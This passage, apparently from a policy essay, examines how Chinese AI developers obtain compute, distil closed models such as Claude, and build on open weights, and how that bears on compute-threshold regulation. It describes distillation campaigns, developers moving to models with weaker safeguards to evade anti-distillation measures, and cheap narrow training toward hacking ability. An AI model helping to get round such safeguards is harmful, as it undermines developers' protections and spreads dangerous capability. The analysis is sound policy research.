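Chinese developers could also replace the rented chips with domestic ones, mainly Huawei's Ascend processors. DeepSeek has gone furthest. According to Huxiu, the company got post-training for V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion total parameters, running on a cluster of about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. But post-training can run on a smaller cluster than the pretraining of a flagship model, where thousands of chips must work together for months and a single failure can stop the run.

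DeepSeek is training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, whose article the Hindustan Times carried. If it succeeds using mainly Huawei hardware, that would show that Chinese chips can train a large model. DeepSeek's reputation for training in China doesn't show that it uses Chinese chips, because Chinese companies have built several large domestic clusters with smuggled Nvidia chips. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek and three other Chinese developers used Nvidia's Blackwell chips for their latest models.

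One successful run also wouldn't show that there are enough chips for everyone. According to the Journal, China is at least ten years behind the United States in making the best chips. Huawei tries to compensate by joining very large numbers of weaker processors into one system. It plans two new chips for 2027, but they will still trail Nvidia's best, based on both companies' published specifications. Buildings and power seem to be less of a problem. Huxiu describes a planned 800-megawatt site at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, where the first 120 megawatts took a year to deliver.

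Triolo says the Chinese industry still struggles to supply enough capacity for training, and calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs. Chan expects Chinese models to fall further behind the leading American ones in the near term, and says developers that have already adapted their software to Chinese hardware will have a head start. Moonshot, which has relied on renting Nvidia chips abroad, is only now planning to approach Chinese chipmakers. In the longer term, Chan thinks the change could make the Chinese industry less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. If so, the rental rule might hold Chinese developers back for a few years but leave the United States with less control over their compute afterwards.

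## Training on the outputs of closed models

Distillation probably lets a trailing developer reach a given level of general ability with several times less compute, though not ten times less. The saving can be far larger on narrow tests. American companies and agencies accuse Chinese developers of distilling closed models on an enormous scale, and safeguards introduced in 2026 seem to have slowed some of these developers.

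### What a stronger model's answer teaches

Most text on the web is poor training data for problem-solving. A forum post may give the solution to an equation but leave out the steps, and a model in pretraining also uses compute to predict names, phrasing and much else unrelated to equations. A strong model can write out the steps. Another model trained on its answers learns how to get from each step to the next, and nearly all the training compute goes into the skill the developer wants.

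Reinforcement learning also concentrates on that skill, but the model has to find a good solution before it can learn from one. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 made 16 attempts at each question during training (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Suppose a small model solves a hard problem once in a thousand attempts. The chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999^16, or 1.6%. Otherwise, all 16 fail and get the same score, so the model learns nothing from the question. A single correct solution from a stronger model would give it something to imitate at every token.

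According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's solutions did better on MATH, a set of competition problems, than a model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning. A plausible reason is that small models can carry out the kind of reasoning in R1's solutions but rarely discover it by trial and error. The second model might still have discovered it in a much longer training run, so the result is better evidence that imitation takes little compute than that small models can learn this reasoning only by imitation.

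"Distillation" originally meant something stricter than training on answers. At each point in a text, the teacher gives every possible next token x a probability p(x), and the student gives it a probability q(x). In strict distillation, the student's loss compares the two sets of probabilities:

loss = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

When the student trains on generated text, it sees only the token x* that the teacher happened to pick:

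loss = −log q(x*)

Suppose the teacher gives one continuation a probability of 90% and another 8%. Strict distillation trains the student on both probabilities at once. A student trained on generated text would need dozens of samples to learn how likely the second continuation is. The two losses are the same when averaged over enough samples, so training on generated text teaches the student the same thing less efficiently. Anyone can compute the probabilities needed for strict distillation from open weights, but customers of a closed model normally get only text.

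### How much compute it saves

DeepSeek used R1 to teach several smaller models, including four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. It fine-tuned them on about 800,000 samples. In his Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho describes this as strict distillation, but Guo and colleagues trained the students on generated text. Ho gives their scores on a mathematics competition (AIME), the MATH problems and graduate-level science questions (GPQA):

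| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The training itself took very little compute. At about 5,000 tokens each, the samples total 4 billion tokens, so by the 6ND formula, training the largest student on them once takes 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP. Sixteen H100s could do that in about half a day at the rate Scher and colleagues assume. This leaves out the far larger amount of compute Alibaba had already used to pretrain Qwen2.5.

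How much the smallest student seems to have learned depends on the test. It scores 86% as high as R1 on MATH but only 36% as high on AIME. On GPQA, where guessing among four options would score about 25%, it beats guessing by only 9 points, compared with 46 for R1. Measuring distillation by MATH alone would therefore overstate how much of R1's ability a tiny model can hold.

The estimated compute saving varies just as much. Ho estimates that distilled students matched the GPQA scores of ordinary models that used several times more pretraining compute. On MATH, the factor was in the hundreds or higher. This is probably because a few thousand tokens can demonstrate a method of calculation but can't supply much of the scientific knowledge that a model picks up in pretraining. A small student also has less room to store that knowledge. Distilled models may also be tuned to the benchmarks used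 to judge them.

Evidence about general ability is much thinner. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. For models of equal size, that is a sixfold saving in compute under the 6ND formula. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, and better data or methods may account for some of the gain, so Ho treats six as an upper bound on what distillation contributed to Olmo 3. Distillation could still contribute more in other models. His other example is OpenAI's "mini" models, which may have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the small models do noticeably worse on some benchmarks, especially those that test factual recall. OpenAI also had full access to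 the teacher models, which an outside developer wouldn't have.

Ho's "weak" guess is that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. If distillation makes a follower's compute go three times as far, a tenfold gap becomes a 3.3-fold one. The expected lag then falls from ten months to about five if the leaders' effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or from eight months to about four if it grows 30-fold. If open models really are closer to the leading models than their compute predicts, distillation could therefore explain why.

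A threefold saving would also mean that closed models' outputs replace two-thirds of the compute, so the defender's second premise, that they don't replace most of it, would be false as stated. The defender could still make the weaker claim that training needs a lot of compute, since a model that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP would still take about 3 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold and needs a large data centre. A regulator could allow for distillation by lowering the threshold, as long as the saving stays below tenfold.

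That may be too optimistic if a developer wants only one dangerous skill. Ho expects much bigger savings on narrow abilities, and hacking is like mathematics in that a computer can often check whether an attempt worked.

### What imitation leaves out

A student model trained on a teacher's good solutions gets few examples of the situations its own mistakes lead to. This matters little for short answers, but in a 30-step task, a student that makes a mistake at the fifth step may end up in a situation that none of its examples cover. In reinforcement learning, the student learns from the situations its own actions produce. Ho cites researcher Nathan Lambert's view that reasoning well across many kinds of environment typically requires large-scale reinforcement learning as well as distillation.

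In DeepSeek's own tests, reinforcement learning raised the AIME score of a version of R1 from 59% to 74% after it had been fine-tuned on a small set of worked examples. Another version, R1-Zero, learned by reinforcement learning without such examples and reached 77.9%, close to the final model's 79.8%. Guo and colleagues conclude that the key requirements are hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough compute for reinforcement learning.

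A closed model can supply part of what reinforcement learning needs. In its February 2026 post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, and that developers can use a stronger model to write tens of thousands of practice tasks. The developer of the student model still needs chips to generate the student's attempts and update it, so Anthropic argues that limits on chips also limit distillation. That argument holds for reinforcement learning and for pretraining a good student, but hardly for training the student to imitate the closed model's answers. Training a model of DeepSeek V4 Pro's size on 100 billion tokens of answers would take 2.9 × 10^22 FLOP, 0.3% of V4 Pro's pretraining compute.

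### Accusations and denials

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in 2025, after the success of R1, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic's accusations in 2026 were more detailed. In February it named three companies and counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June it accused Alibaba of generating 28.8 million in about six weeks, as Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* recounts. By September it was naming seven companies, and the figures in its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) add up to about 190 million exchanges:

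| Company | February report | September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Z.ai | Not named | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
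| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count | |

Nobody should add the June figure to Alibaba's September one, because the periods overlap.

Ho estimates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens by February, assuming 10,000 tokens per exchange, which is 25 times what the models distilled from R1 needed. At the same length per exchange, Alibaba's exchanges would come to 1.5 trillion tokens and DeepSeek's in the February report to 1.5 billion. But an exchange isn't always a training example. Anthropic says Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected, and that Moonshot answered some of its own customers with Claude's responses and saved at least some of those responses.

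The counts also don't measure how much the models improved. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial", but the company couldn't quantify them precisely, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. In September, Anthropic said its own research had found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected. It said it had also found that distillation can help a student model acquire dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. This is plausible, since general reasoning helps with both, and it would mean that a developer can't prevent such transfer just by having its model refuse dangerous questions. But Anthropic gave no figures for either finding, and it competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported export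 controls.

In a joint advisory of September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accuse six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), they also dispute DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million because it omits the cost of the data DeepSeek distilled. The same objection applies to any comparison of training compute, since the total for a distilled model doesn't include the compute that went into the model it learned from.

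"Core" seems too strong, given how much Z.ai and MiniMax spend on their own experiments. R1-Zero is also evidence that DeepSeek could produce most of R1's mathematical ability without a teacher. However, DeepSeek's base model had some indirect help. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages used to pretrain it contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. They say DeepSeek did not deliberately add OpenAI's synthetic data in the last phase of pretraining, but that statement does not cover the data it used afterwards.

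In July, Moonshot credited Kimi K3's performance to its architecture and rejected suggestions that distillation explained it. Two months later, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, the American agencies said that Moonshot had trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable model on general sale. VOA reports that OpenAI separately linked an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot may be right about the architecture and still have used Claude's answers, because a new architecture mostly improves pretraining and the answers mostly improve post-training. Measuring how much each contributed would require training K3 again without the disputed data.

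The other companies have given little public response. Alibaba did not immediately reply to a request for comment in September, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). China's foreign ministry called the American accusations a groundless smear, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026).

People also disagree about where ordinary practice ends and fraud begins, a debate that Lichtenberg (2026) says has gone on for years. American companies routinely distil their own models, and OpenAI points out that Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had trained on OpenAI's outputs. Anthropic reserves the term "illicit distillation" for covert, unauthorised copying on an industrial scale. The distinction matters in law and commerce, but permission doesn't affect what a student model learns from an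 answer.

### What the safeguards have done

Anthropic now shows customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, which makes the answers less useful for training other models. It also tries to detect and block distillation. The American agencies suggest that developers vary their models' answers or answer suspected distillers with a weaker model.

There are some signs that such measures work. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to learn hacking skills from Claude Fable before releasing GLM-5.3, and gave up after Fable's safeguards made the results worse. In addition to the source who partly blamed safeguards for the delay to GLM-5.5, The Business Times reports that another source told Reuters that safeguards had slowed Moonshot. This second source is familiar with Moonshot and has no obvious reason to exaggerate the success of American safeguards. But neither source said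 how much delay the safeguards caused.

Both developers also looked for other models to learn from. Z.ai turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because, Anthropic says, Z.ai's staff thought those models had weaker safeguards. Moonshot turned to Google's and Meta's models. A trailing developer can therefore learn from the best poorly protected model, so one company's safeguards help only to the extent that its competitors' models are worse or equally hard to copy. If all the leading companies protected their models well, the formula suggests that losing a threefold benefit would add four or five months to the lag. The effect would take time to appear because developers keep the answers they have already collected.

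Withholding a model from the public is a more reliable safeguard against distillation. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which are not available to the general public. But a company that withholds its best model gives up most of the revenue from it, and competitors may sell a model nearly as good.

### Closed teachers and open ones

Banning the open release of narrow models would not stop Chinese developers from distilling Claude, because Claude is a closed model that is sold commercially. Governments that want to prevent this would have to regulate how companies sell access to closed general models, for example by requiring them to check who their large customers are.

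The tiered regime would still limit how far the copied ability spreads. At present, Moonshot can train on a closed model's answers and publish the result for anyone to download. A rule against publishing general models would stop any developer within its reach from releasing such a model, so the ability would spread to one more company instead of to everyone.

Open general models can themselves be teachers, as R1 was. Anyone who has R1's weights can see its full reasoning and its token probabilities. Generating the 4 billion tokens its students needed would take about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, at two operations per active parameter per token. The total would be somewhat higher if many answers were wrong and had to be thrown away.

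Strict distillation at pretraining scale takes much more compute. Suppose a developer trains an 8-billion-parameter student on 15 trillion tokens and wants R1's probabilities for every token. Running R1 over the text takes 2 × (37 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, about 1.5 times the compute needed to train the student. Meta used a related method for some Llama 4 models, training the smaller ones alongside a much larger one. Ho thinks outsiders would find this hard to imitate through a closed model's service. Open weights would give them the necessary access, but they would still need the compute.

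The main limitation of an open teacher is that it trails the frontier. Someone who trains a model to match the best open model's general ability starts with a teacher six to eight months behind the frontier, and loses more time on training. There is also little reason to distill an open model for many kinds of misuse, since anyone with its weights can use it directly. Distillation is useful mainly to people who can't afford to run the teacher. R1 has 671 billion parameters in total and needs a server, but its 14-billion-parameter student fits on a good consumer graphics card and scores within about ten points of it on AIME.

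A student model can outperform its teacher on tasks where answers can be checked. If a teacher solves a certain kind of problem 30% of the time, eight attempts will include at least one correct solution 94% of the time. A student trained only on the correct solutions could then succeed more often than the teacher on a single attempt. This doesn't help with problems the teacher never solves, and it works poorly for tasks such as planning laboratory work, where checking an answer may take weeks. To go much further, the developer would need a better base model or a lot of reinforcement learning, and both take compute.

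Under the strict form of the tiered regime, small developers would therefore have only the open teacher models already released, which would fall further behind the frontier every month. The looser form would allow new open teacher models to be released, up to a set level of ability. Under either form, a developer with enough money could learn more from a commercially available closed model, unless the model's owner had protected it well.

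## How much an open model saves the builder of a stronger one

Someone who builds on an open model needs compute only for what they add. A small addition can make a model much better at one kind of task. Cursor, which makes programming software, is the clearest case of a company catching up with the best closed models this way. But it used several times as much compute on its additions as the open model had taken to train, and it caught up only at coding.

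### Ways of adding to a model, and what they cost

Fine-tuning usually takes little compute, around 1% of what pretraining takes by Heim and Koessler's figure from early 2024. Reinforcement learning can take even less. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 48,000 mathematics problems, running 200 rounds with 512 problems per round and 16 attempts at each problem. Even if every attempt had reached the maximum length of 16,384 tokens, generating and learning from them would have taken about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Pretraining a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens would take over 400 times as much. This run shows how little compute a useful one can take, but it isn't typical, since leading companies use far more for reinforcement learning.

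In continued pretraining, a developer resumes training a model to predict the next token, using new text that is often about one subject. This stage can be brief or larger than the original run. *Parallel Scaling Law for Language Models* (2025) trained a model on 1 trillion tokens, then on 20 billion more so that it could process several versions of each input in parallel. The second stage used 2% as many tokens, though each one took more compute. When the model also wrote out its reasoning, its score on a test of school mathematics improved by about 8%.

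A developer can give a model tools without using any training compute, by writing software that lets it run commands, read files and keep notes. The choice of software alone can change the model's results. Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1% on a test of repairing programs in several languages when Cursor ran it, and 73.0% when Moonshot did, according to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

Users can also let a model reason for longer or make many attempts. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training might require only 10^24 if the model uses more compute at run time. His figures are illustrative, and repeated attempts help most when someone can check the answers. But he is right that the legal thresholds don't count compute used at run time. Barnett points out that dangerous amounts of run-time compute might require large clusters that governments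 already monitor. This is less reassuring about someone with a single target, who may need far less compute than someone running a model on thousands of tasks. A model with 37 billion active parameters needs 7.4 × 10^19 operations to generate a billion tokens. Sixteen H100s could perform that many in just over an hour at the speed Scher and colleagues assume for training, though generating text is usually less efficient.

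| Addition | Training compute relative to the base |
|---|---|
| Tools, longer reasoning, repeated attempts | None |
| Reinforcement learning by Cheng and colleagues | Under 0.3%, if pretraining used 15 trillion tokens |
| Typical fine-tuning in early 2024 | About 1% |
| All the training between DeepSeek-V3 and V3.2 | About 27%, by Epoch AI's estimates |
| Cursor's Composer 2, built on Kimi K2.5 | About 300% |
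| Cursor's Composer 2.5, built on Kimi K2.5 | About 570% |

### A tenth more compute

Suppose a company publishes a general model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, about as much as DeepSeek's open models of 2025. A newcomer who trains it further with a tenth as much compute, 4 × 10^23 FLOP, gets a model with 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP of total training and pays for only 9% of it. At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, the further training costs about $280,000, while training the whole model from scratch would cost $3.1 million.

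If the model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, as DeepSeek-V3 does, the added compute is enough for 1.8 trillion tokens of continued pretraining. Reinforcement learning takes about eight operations per active parameter for each token, two to generate it and six to learn from it, so the same compute is enough for 135 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each, or 16 attempts at each of more than 8 million problems. Few newcomers have that many good problems, so most would run short of data before chips.

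The finished model has less than half the training compute needed to reach the European threshold and about a twenty-third of that needed to reach the Californian one. The EU has a separate test for people who modify someone else's model. Under the guidelines described in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they become the legal provider of a general-purpose model only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. Here a third is 1.3 × 10^24 operations, so the newcomer could add three times as much compute as in the example without becoming the provider. Above that limit, the duties generally cover only the modification. However, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, someone who substantially modifies a model with systemic risk must meet all the systemic-risk duties. The guidelines aren't binding,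 and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act.

The test becomes much stricter if the newcomer doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it. According to Freshfields, the limit for a model without systemic risk is then a third of 10^23. The compute added in the example is twelve times that limit. But anyone can estimate the original model's compute from published parameter and token counts.

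Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the one-third test applies only to outsiders. If the original developer trains its model further, the result counts as the same model and the developer keeps its existing duties. The test could also miss a series of modifications. If four unconnected developers modified a model in turn, each adding 30% to its total training compute, that total would nearly triple. On a natural reading of the rule, none of them would become a provider.

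The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit the addition in the example because it limits modifications of older models to 10^23 FLOP, which is 2.5% of what this base took to train. The treaty needs such a limit because, by their count, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals for international agreements and lists a fixed limit on post-training only for this treaty.

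The treaty's limit would still allow a lot of improvement that takes little compute. The reinforcement learning by Cheng and colleagues used at most a thirtieth of the limit and wouldn't have needed approval. By Epoch's estimates, however, DeepSeek used about 9 × 10^23 FLOP to turn V3 into V3.2, which is nine times the limit. The treaty would therefore have stopped the best-documented case of a developer keeping pace with the frontier by improving an old base model.

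### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or draw them out?

Reinforcement learning might teach a model new ways to solve problems, or it might make the model use the methods it already has more often. In the second case, a weak base model would limit how far later training could go, and pretraining compute would stay important.

Researchers test this by letting the model try each problem many times. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and Pass@1024 is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in 1,024 attempts. If training only improves the model's choice among methods it already uses, Pass@1 should rise without much change in Pass@1024.

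Cheng and colleagues most often found that Pass@1 rose while Pass@1024 fell, especially in mathematics. For example, a base model might solve each of two test problems in a tenth of its attempts. If the trained model solved the first problem nine times in ten but never solved the second, Pass@1 would rise from 10% to 45%, while Pass@1024 would fall from nearly 100% to 50%.

On a puzzle task called BoxNet, where the base model rarely succeeded, Pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and Pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Both could rise without the model learning a new method. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of solving it within 1,024. Raising its success rate to one in 100 would make a solution within 1,024 attempts almost certain.

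They also compared the strategies used by the model before and after training, with 16 solutions from each version to each of 240 questions. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. But 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 solutions to the same question. Some of these strategies may be new. Others are probably rare, since a strategy that the base model uses 2% of the time would be missing from 16 solutions 72% of the time.

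Cursor reports a more favourable result from a much larger run. As it trained Composer 2 on realistic programming tasks, both the average score and the best score from several attempts kept rising. Cursor concludes that reinforcement learning was widening the range of problems the model could solve. A run of this size may well do things that 200 rounds on mathematics can't. However, Cheng and colleagues prove in a simplified model that making rare strategies more common can produce the same pattern, so Cursor's result fits either explanation.

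For someone who wants to misuse a model, the difference matters less than it seems. A method that works once in 10,000 attempts is of little use to an attacker who can't check which attempt worked. If a small amount of training makes the method work half the time, the attacker has in effect gained an ability, regardless of where it came from.

Training on one subject also has unpredictable effects on others. Training on the same mathematics problems shifted the performance of Qwen and one of Google's Gemma models in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics. In a more encouraging experiment, *Composition-RL* (2026) trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on harder problems made by combining ones from a set of about 12,000. Continuing from the original problems to the combined ones raised its score by 9.7 points on competition mathematics and 5.2 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test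 of knowledge and reasoning. A newcomer may therefore get some general improvement from narrow training, but can't count on it.

### Why additions give less and less

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) finds that results improve slowly at first, then quickly, and finally level off. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), gives the formula:

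r = r₀ + (A − r₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here r is the success rate after C FLOP of reinforcement learning, r₀ is the rate before it and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose r₀ is 30%, A is 60% and B is 1. The success rate reaches 45% at C_mid, 54% with four times as much compute and 57% with ten times as much. Going from ten times to a hundred times adds about 2 points.

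Better methods or a better base model can raise the performance ceiling. The survey reports that a much larger model matched and then surpassed an 8-billion-parameter model with one-sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement learning compute. Pretraining therefore still matters, but the result also strengthens the case against releasing strong base models, because someone who downloads one probably also needs less compute for the reinforcement learning that follows.

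Continued pretraining has its own diminishing returns. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, ran over 450 experiments in which they trained a base and then either continued on code or mathematics, or enlarged the model and continued. Their results fit this formula:

L = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

L is the loss after both stages, D₁ the number of tokens used to train the base, and D₂ the number added in the second stage. The other letters are positive constants. Training the base for longer lowers the loss at the start of the second stage, but it brings the exponent on D₂ closer to zero, so each added token helps less. Doubling the added tokens removes 7% of the loss above the floor E if the exponent is −0.10, but only 3% if it is −0.05. A developer planning a large enough second stage may therefore do better to train from scratch.

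The effect may be weaker in practice. Liew and Kato used models with at most about a billion parameters, and they measured loss rather than ability. Their formula also can't hold for every base model, because for a large enough D₁ it implies that more training would make the model worse. When Cursor continued pretraining Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, the loss on Cursor's own code kept falling throughout the run, although each equal improvement took more compute than the last. In a smaller experiment with a Qwen model, Cursor found that a lower loss after continued pretraining led to better results from reinforcement learning.

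### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor built Composer 2, released in March 2026, by further pretraining Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, mostly on code, and then using reinforcement learning in simulated programming sessions. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) quotes a Cursor vice president as saying that only about a quarter of the compute used to train the final model went into the base. Cursor therefore used about three times as much compute as Moonshot had. Composer 2.5, released in May, started from the same weights. Cursor says its own training accounts for 85% of that model's compute, or 5.7 times the base.

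Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If that is right, Composer 2.5 took about 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP in total, and Cursor's share alone was three times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The figures for Composer 2.5 are rough because Cursor may not count compute the way Epoch does.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work in a command line (Terminal-Bench) | 47.3% | 61.7% | 69.3% | 69.4% | 82.7% |
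| Repairing software in several languages (SWE-bench Multilingual) | 65.1% | 73.7% | 79.8% | 80.5% | 77.8% |
| Cursor's own test (CursorBench 3.1) | No score | 52.2% | 63.2% | 64.8% | 64.3% |

Composer 2.5 is level with Opus 4.7 on two of these tests and close behind on the third, though GPT-5.5 is 13 points ahead on Terminal-Bench. Some of the improvement over Kimi K2.5 probably comes from fitting the model to Cursor's software. Composer 2 beat Kimi K2.5 by 25 points on an earlier version of Cursor's own test, which uses its engineers' real sessions, but by only 0.7 points on SWE-bench Multilingual, where it scored 73.7% against the 73.0% Moonshot reported for Kimi K2.5. All three tests measure programming, so they don't show that Composer 2.5 reached the frontier in general ability.

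Few newcomers could repeat what Cursor did. It already had a widely used product, which helped it learn what programmers need, and reportedly more than $2 billion in annualised revenue. It trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it used for Composer 2, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. Using free weights saved Cursor only 15% of the compute, though it also avoided the failed runs and experiments behind Moonshot's pretraining.

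For its next model, Cursor stopped using an open base. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reported in June that Cursor was training a model from scratch, with ten to twenty times the compute of its earlier models. The model was to be about as large as the leading closed ones and was intended for more than coding. Cursor may have wanted to escape criticism for building on a Chinese model, but an open base would also have saved it little. If the new model used ten times the compute of Composer 2.5, starting from Kimi K2.5's weights would have supplied under 2% of that compute. Starting from scratch also let Cursor choose the model's size and design.

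There seems to be no clear public case of a developer reaching the frontier in general ability by building on another company's open model. The best evidence that it could happen is DeepSeek's progress from V3 to V3.2. DeepSeek was working on its own model, but V3's weights were public throughout, so a rival with similar skill and data might have done the same. That rival would have kept pace with the leaders but stayed as far behind them as DeepSeek did.

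### What each kind of open model gives away

The table shows the largest share of a new model's training compute that each open model could supply, assuming none of the open model's training is wasted.

| Open model | Training compute | Share of a 4.4 × 10^24 model | Share of a 10^25 model | Share of a 10^26 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, such as AlphaFold | Varies | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |
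| General, 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10^23 | 16% | 7% | 0.7% |
| General, like DeepSeek's of 2025 | 4 × 10^24 | 91% | 40% | 4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | Already larger | 97% | 10% |

A truly narrow model gives a builder almost no head start towards general capability, however much compute was used to train it. AlphaFold's parameters encode patterns in how proteins fold, so someone building a language model would have to replace them. Whisper's parameters encode some knowledge of language, but only enough to turn speech into text. A developer could use Whisper to make training text from recordings, but this would save work on data and hardly any training compute. If all openly released models were like these, their weights would not undermine the defender's second premise.

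A regulator would still have to decide which models are narrow, and couldn't do that from training compute alone. The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video. But it allows exceptions for large models that can do only a narrow range of tasks, and it may include smaller ones that can do a wide range.

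Releasing a coding model built on a general one, as Code Llama was, can save the builder of a stronger model nearly as much as releasing the general model would. If Cursor published Composer 2.5, which is built on Kimi K2.5, other builders would also get the benefit of Kimi K2.5's general pretraining. Specialised training can weaken a model's other abilities. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on worked mathematics solutions, its results fell across the other subjects they tested. But if specialisation mostly changes which strategies a model chooses, as they propose reinforcement learning does, a little training on other subjects might restore much of the lost ability. It is therefore safer to count a coding model built on a general one as a general model. A model trained only on code from the beginning would be a less useful starting point.

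A small general model gives a newcomer most of what they need to build another of about the same strength. Additions that take little compute can make it much better at chosen tasks, as the experiment with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model showed. A small model saves much less for someone who wants to build a far larger one. The 8-billion-parameter model in the table could supply at most 16% of the compute needed for the first target. Liew and Kato's results suggest that the true saving from enlarging it would be smaller, because its developer has already trained it on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

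The second premise therefore holds for a developer trying to reach the frontier, because the weights of today's open models replace only a small part of a training run of 10^26 FLOP or more. It fails for anyone who only wants a model somewhat better than the best open one. Under a rule against releasing new general models, the old weights would also save less compute as pretraining methods improved. If the compute needed for a given result fell threefold a year, a base model that took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train would save a newcomer only about 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP after two years. Better post-training would partly offset this, since people can apply it to old weights too.

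## Whether dangerous capability stays out of reach of smaller training runs

The efficiency gains that make old weights less valuable also make old capabilities reproducible with less compute. A capability that first takes 10^26 FLOP to train will probably take a tenth of that within about two years, and perhaps within one. If "dangerous" means a fixed level of ability, the defender's third premise is true only temporarily, and it already seems to be false in one part of computer security. The premise may hold for longer if the danger depends on how attackers' abilities compare with those of the people defending against them.

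### Absolute and relative danger

A model is dangerous in the absolute sense if it can do a certain harmful thing, regardless of how good other models are. Barnett uses this sense when he calls a system catastrophically dangerous. A model is dangerous in the relative sense to the extent that it gives attackers a lead over defenders, who may have stronger models.

Suppose a widely used program has 100 hidden flaws. In spring, its maker uses the best closed model to find and fix 70 of them. In autumn, someone releases an open model that can find the 40 easiest. If all 40 are among the 70, an attacker with the open model finds only flaws that the maker has already fixed. The model is still dangerous in the absolute sense, because an attacker could have used it to break into the program before the fixes.

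If one user in ten hasn't installed the fixes, those users are still exposed to all 40 flaws, and the maker's stronger model doesn't protect them. Relative safety therefore depends on how quickly fixes reach users as well as on who has the better model.

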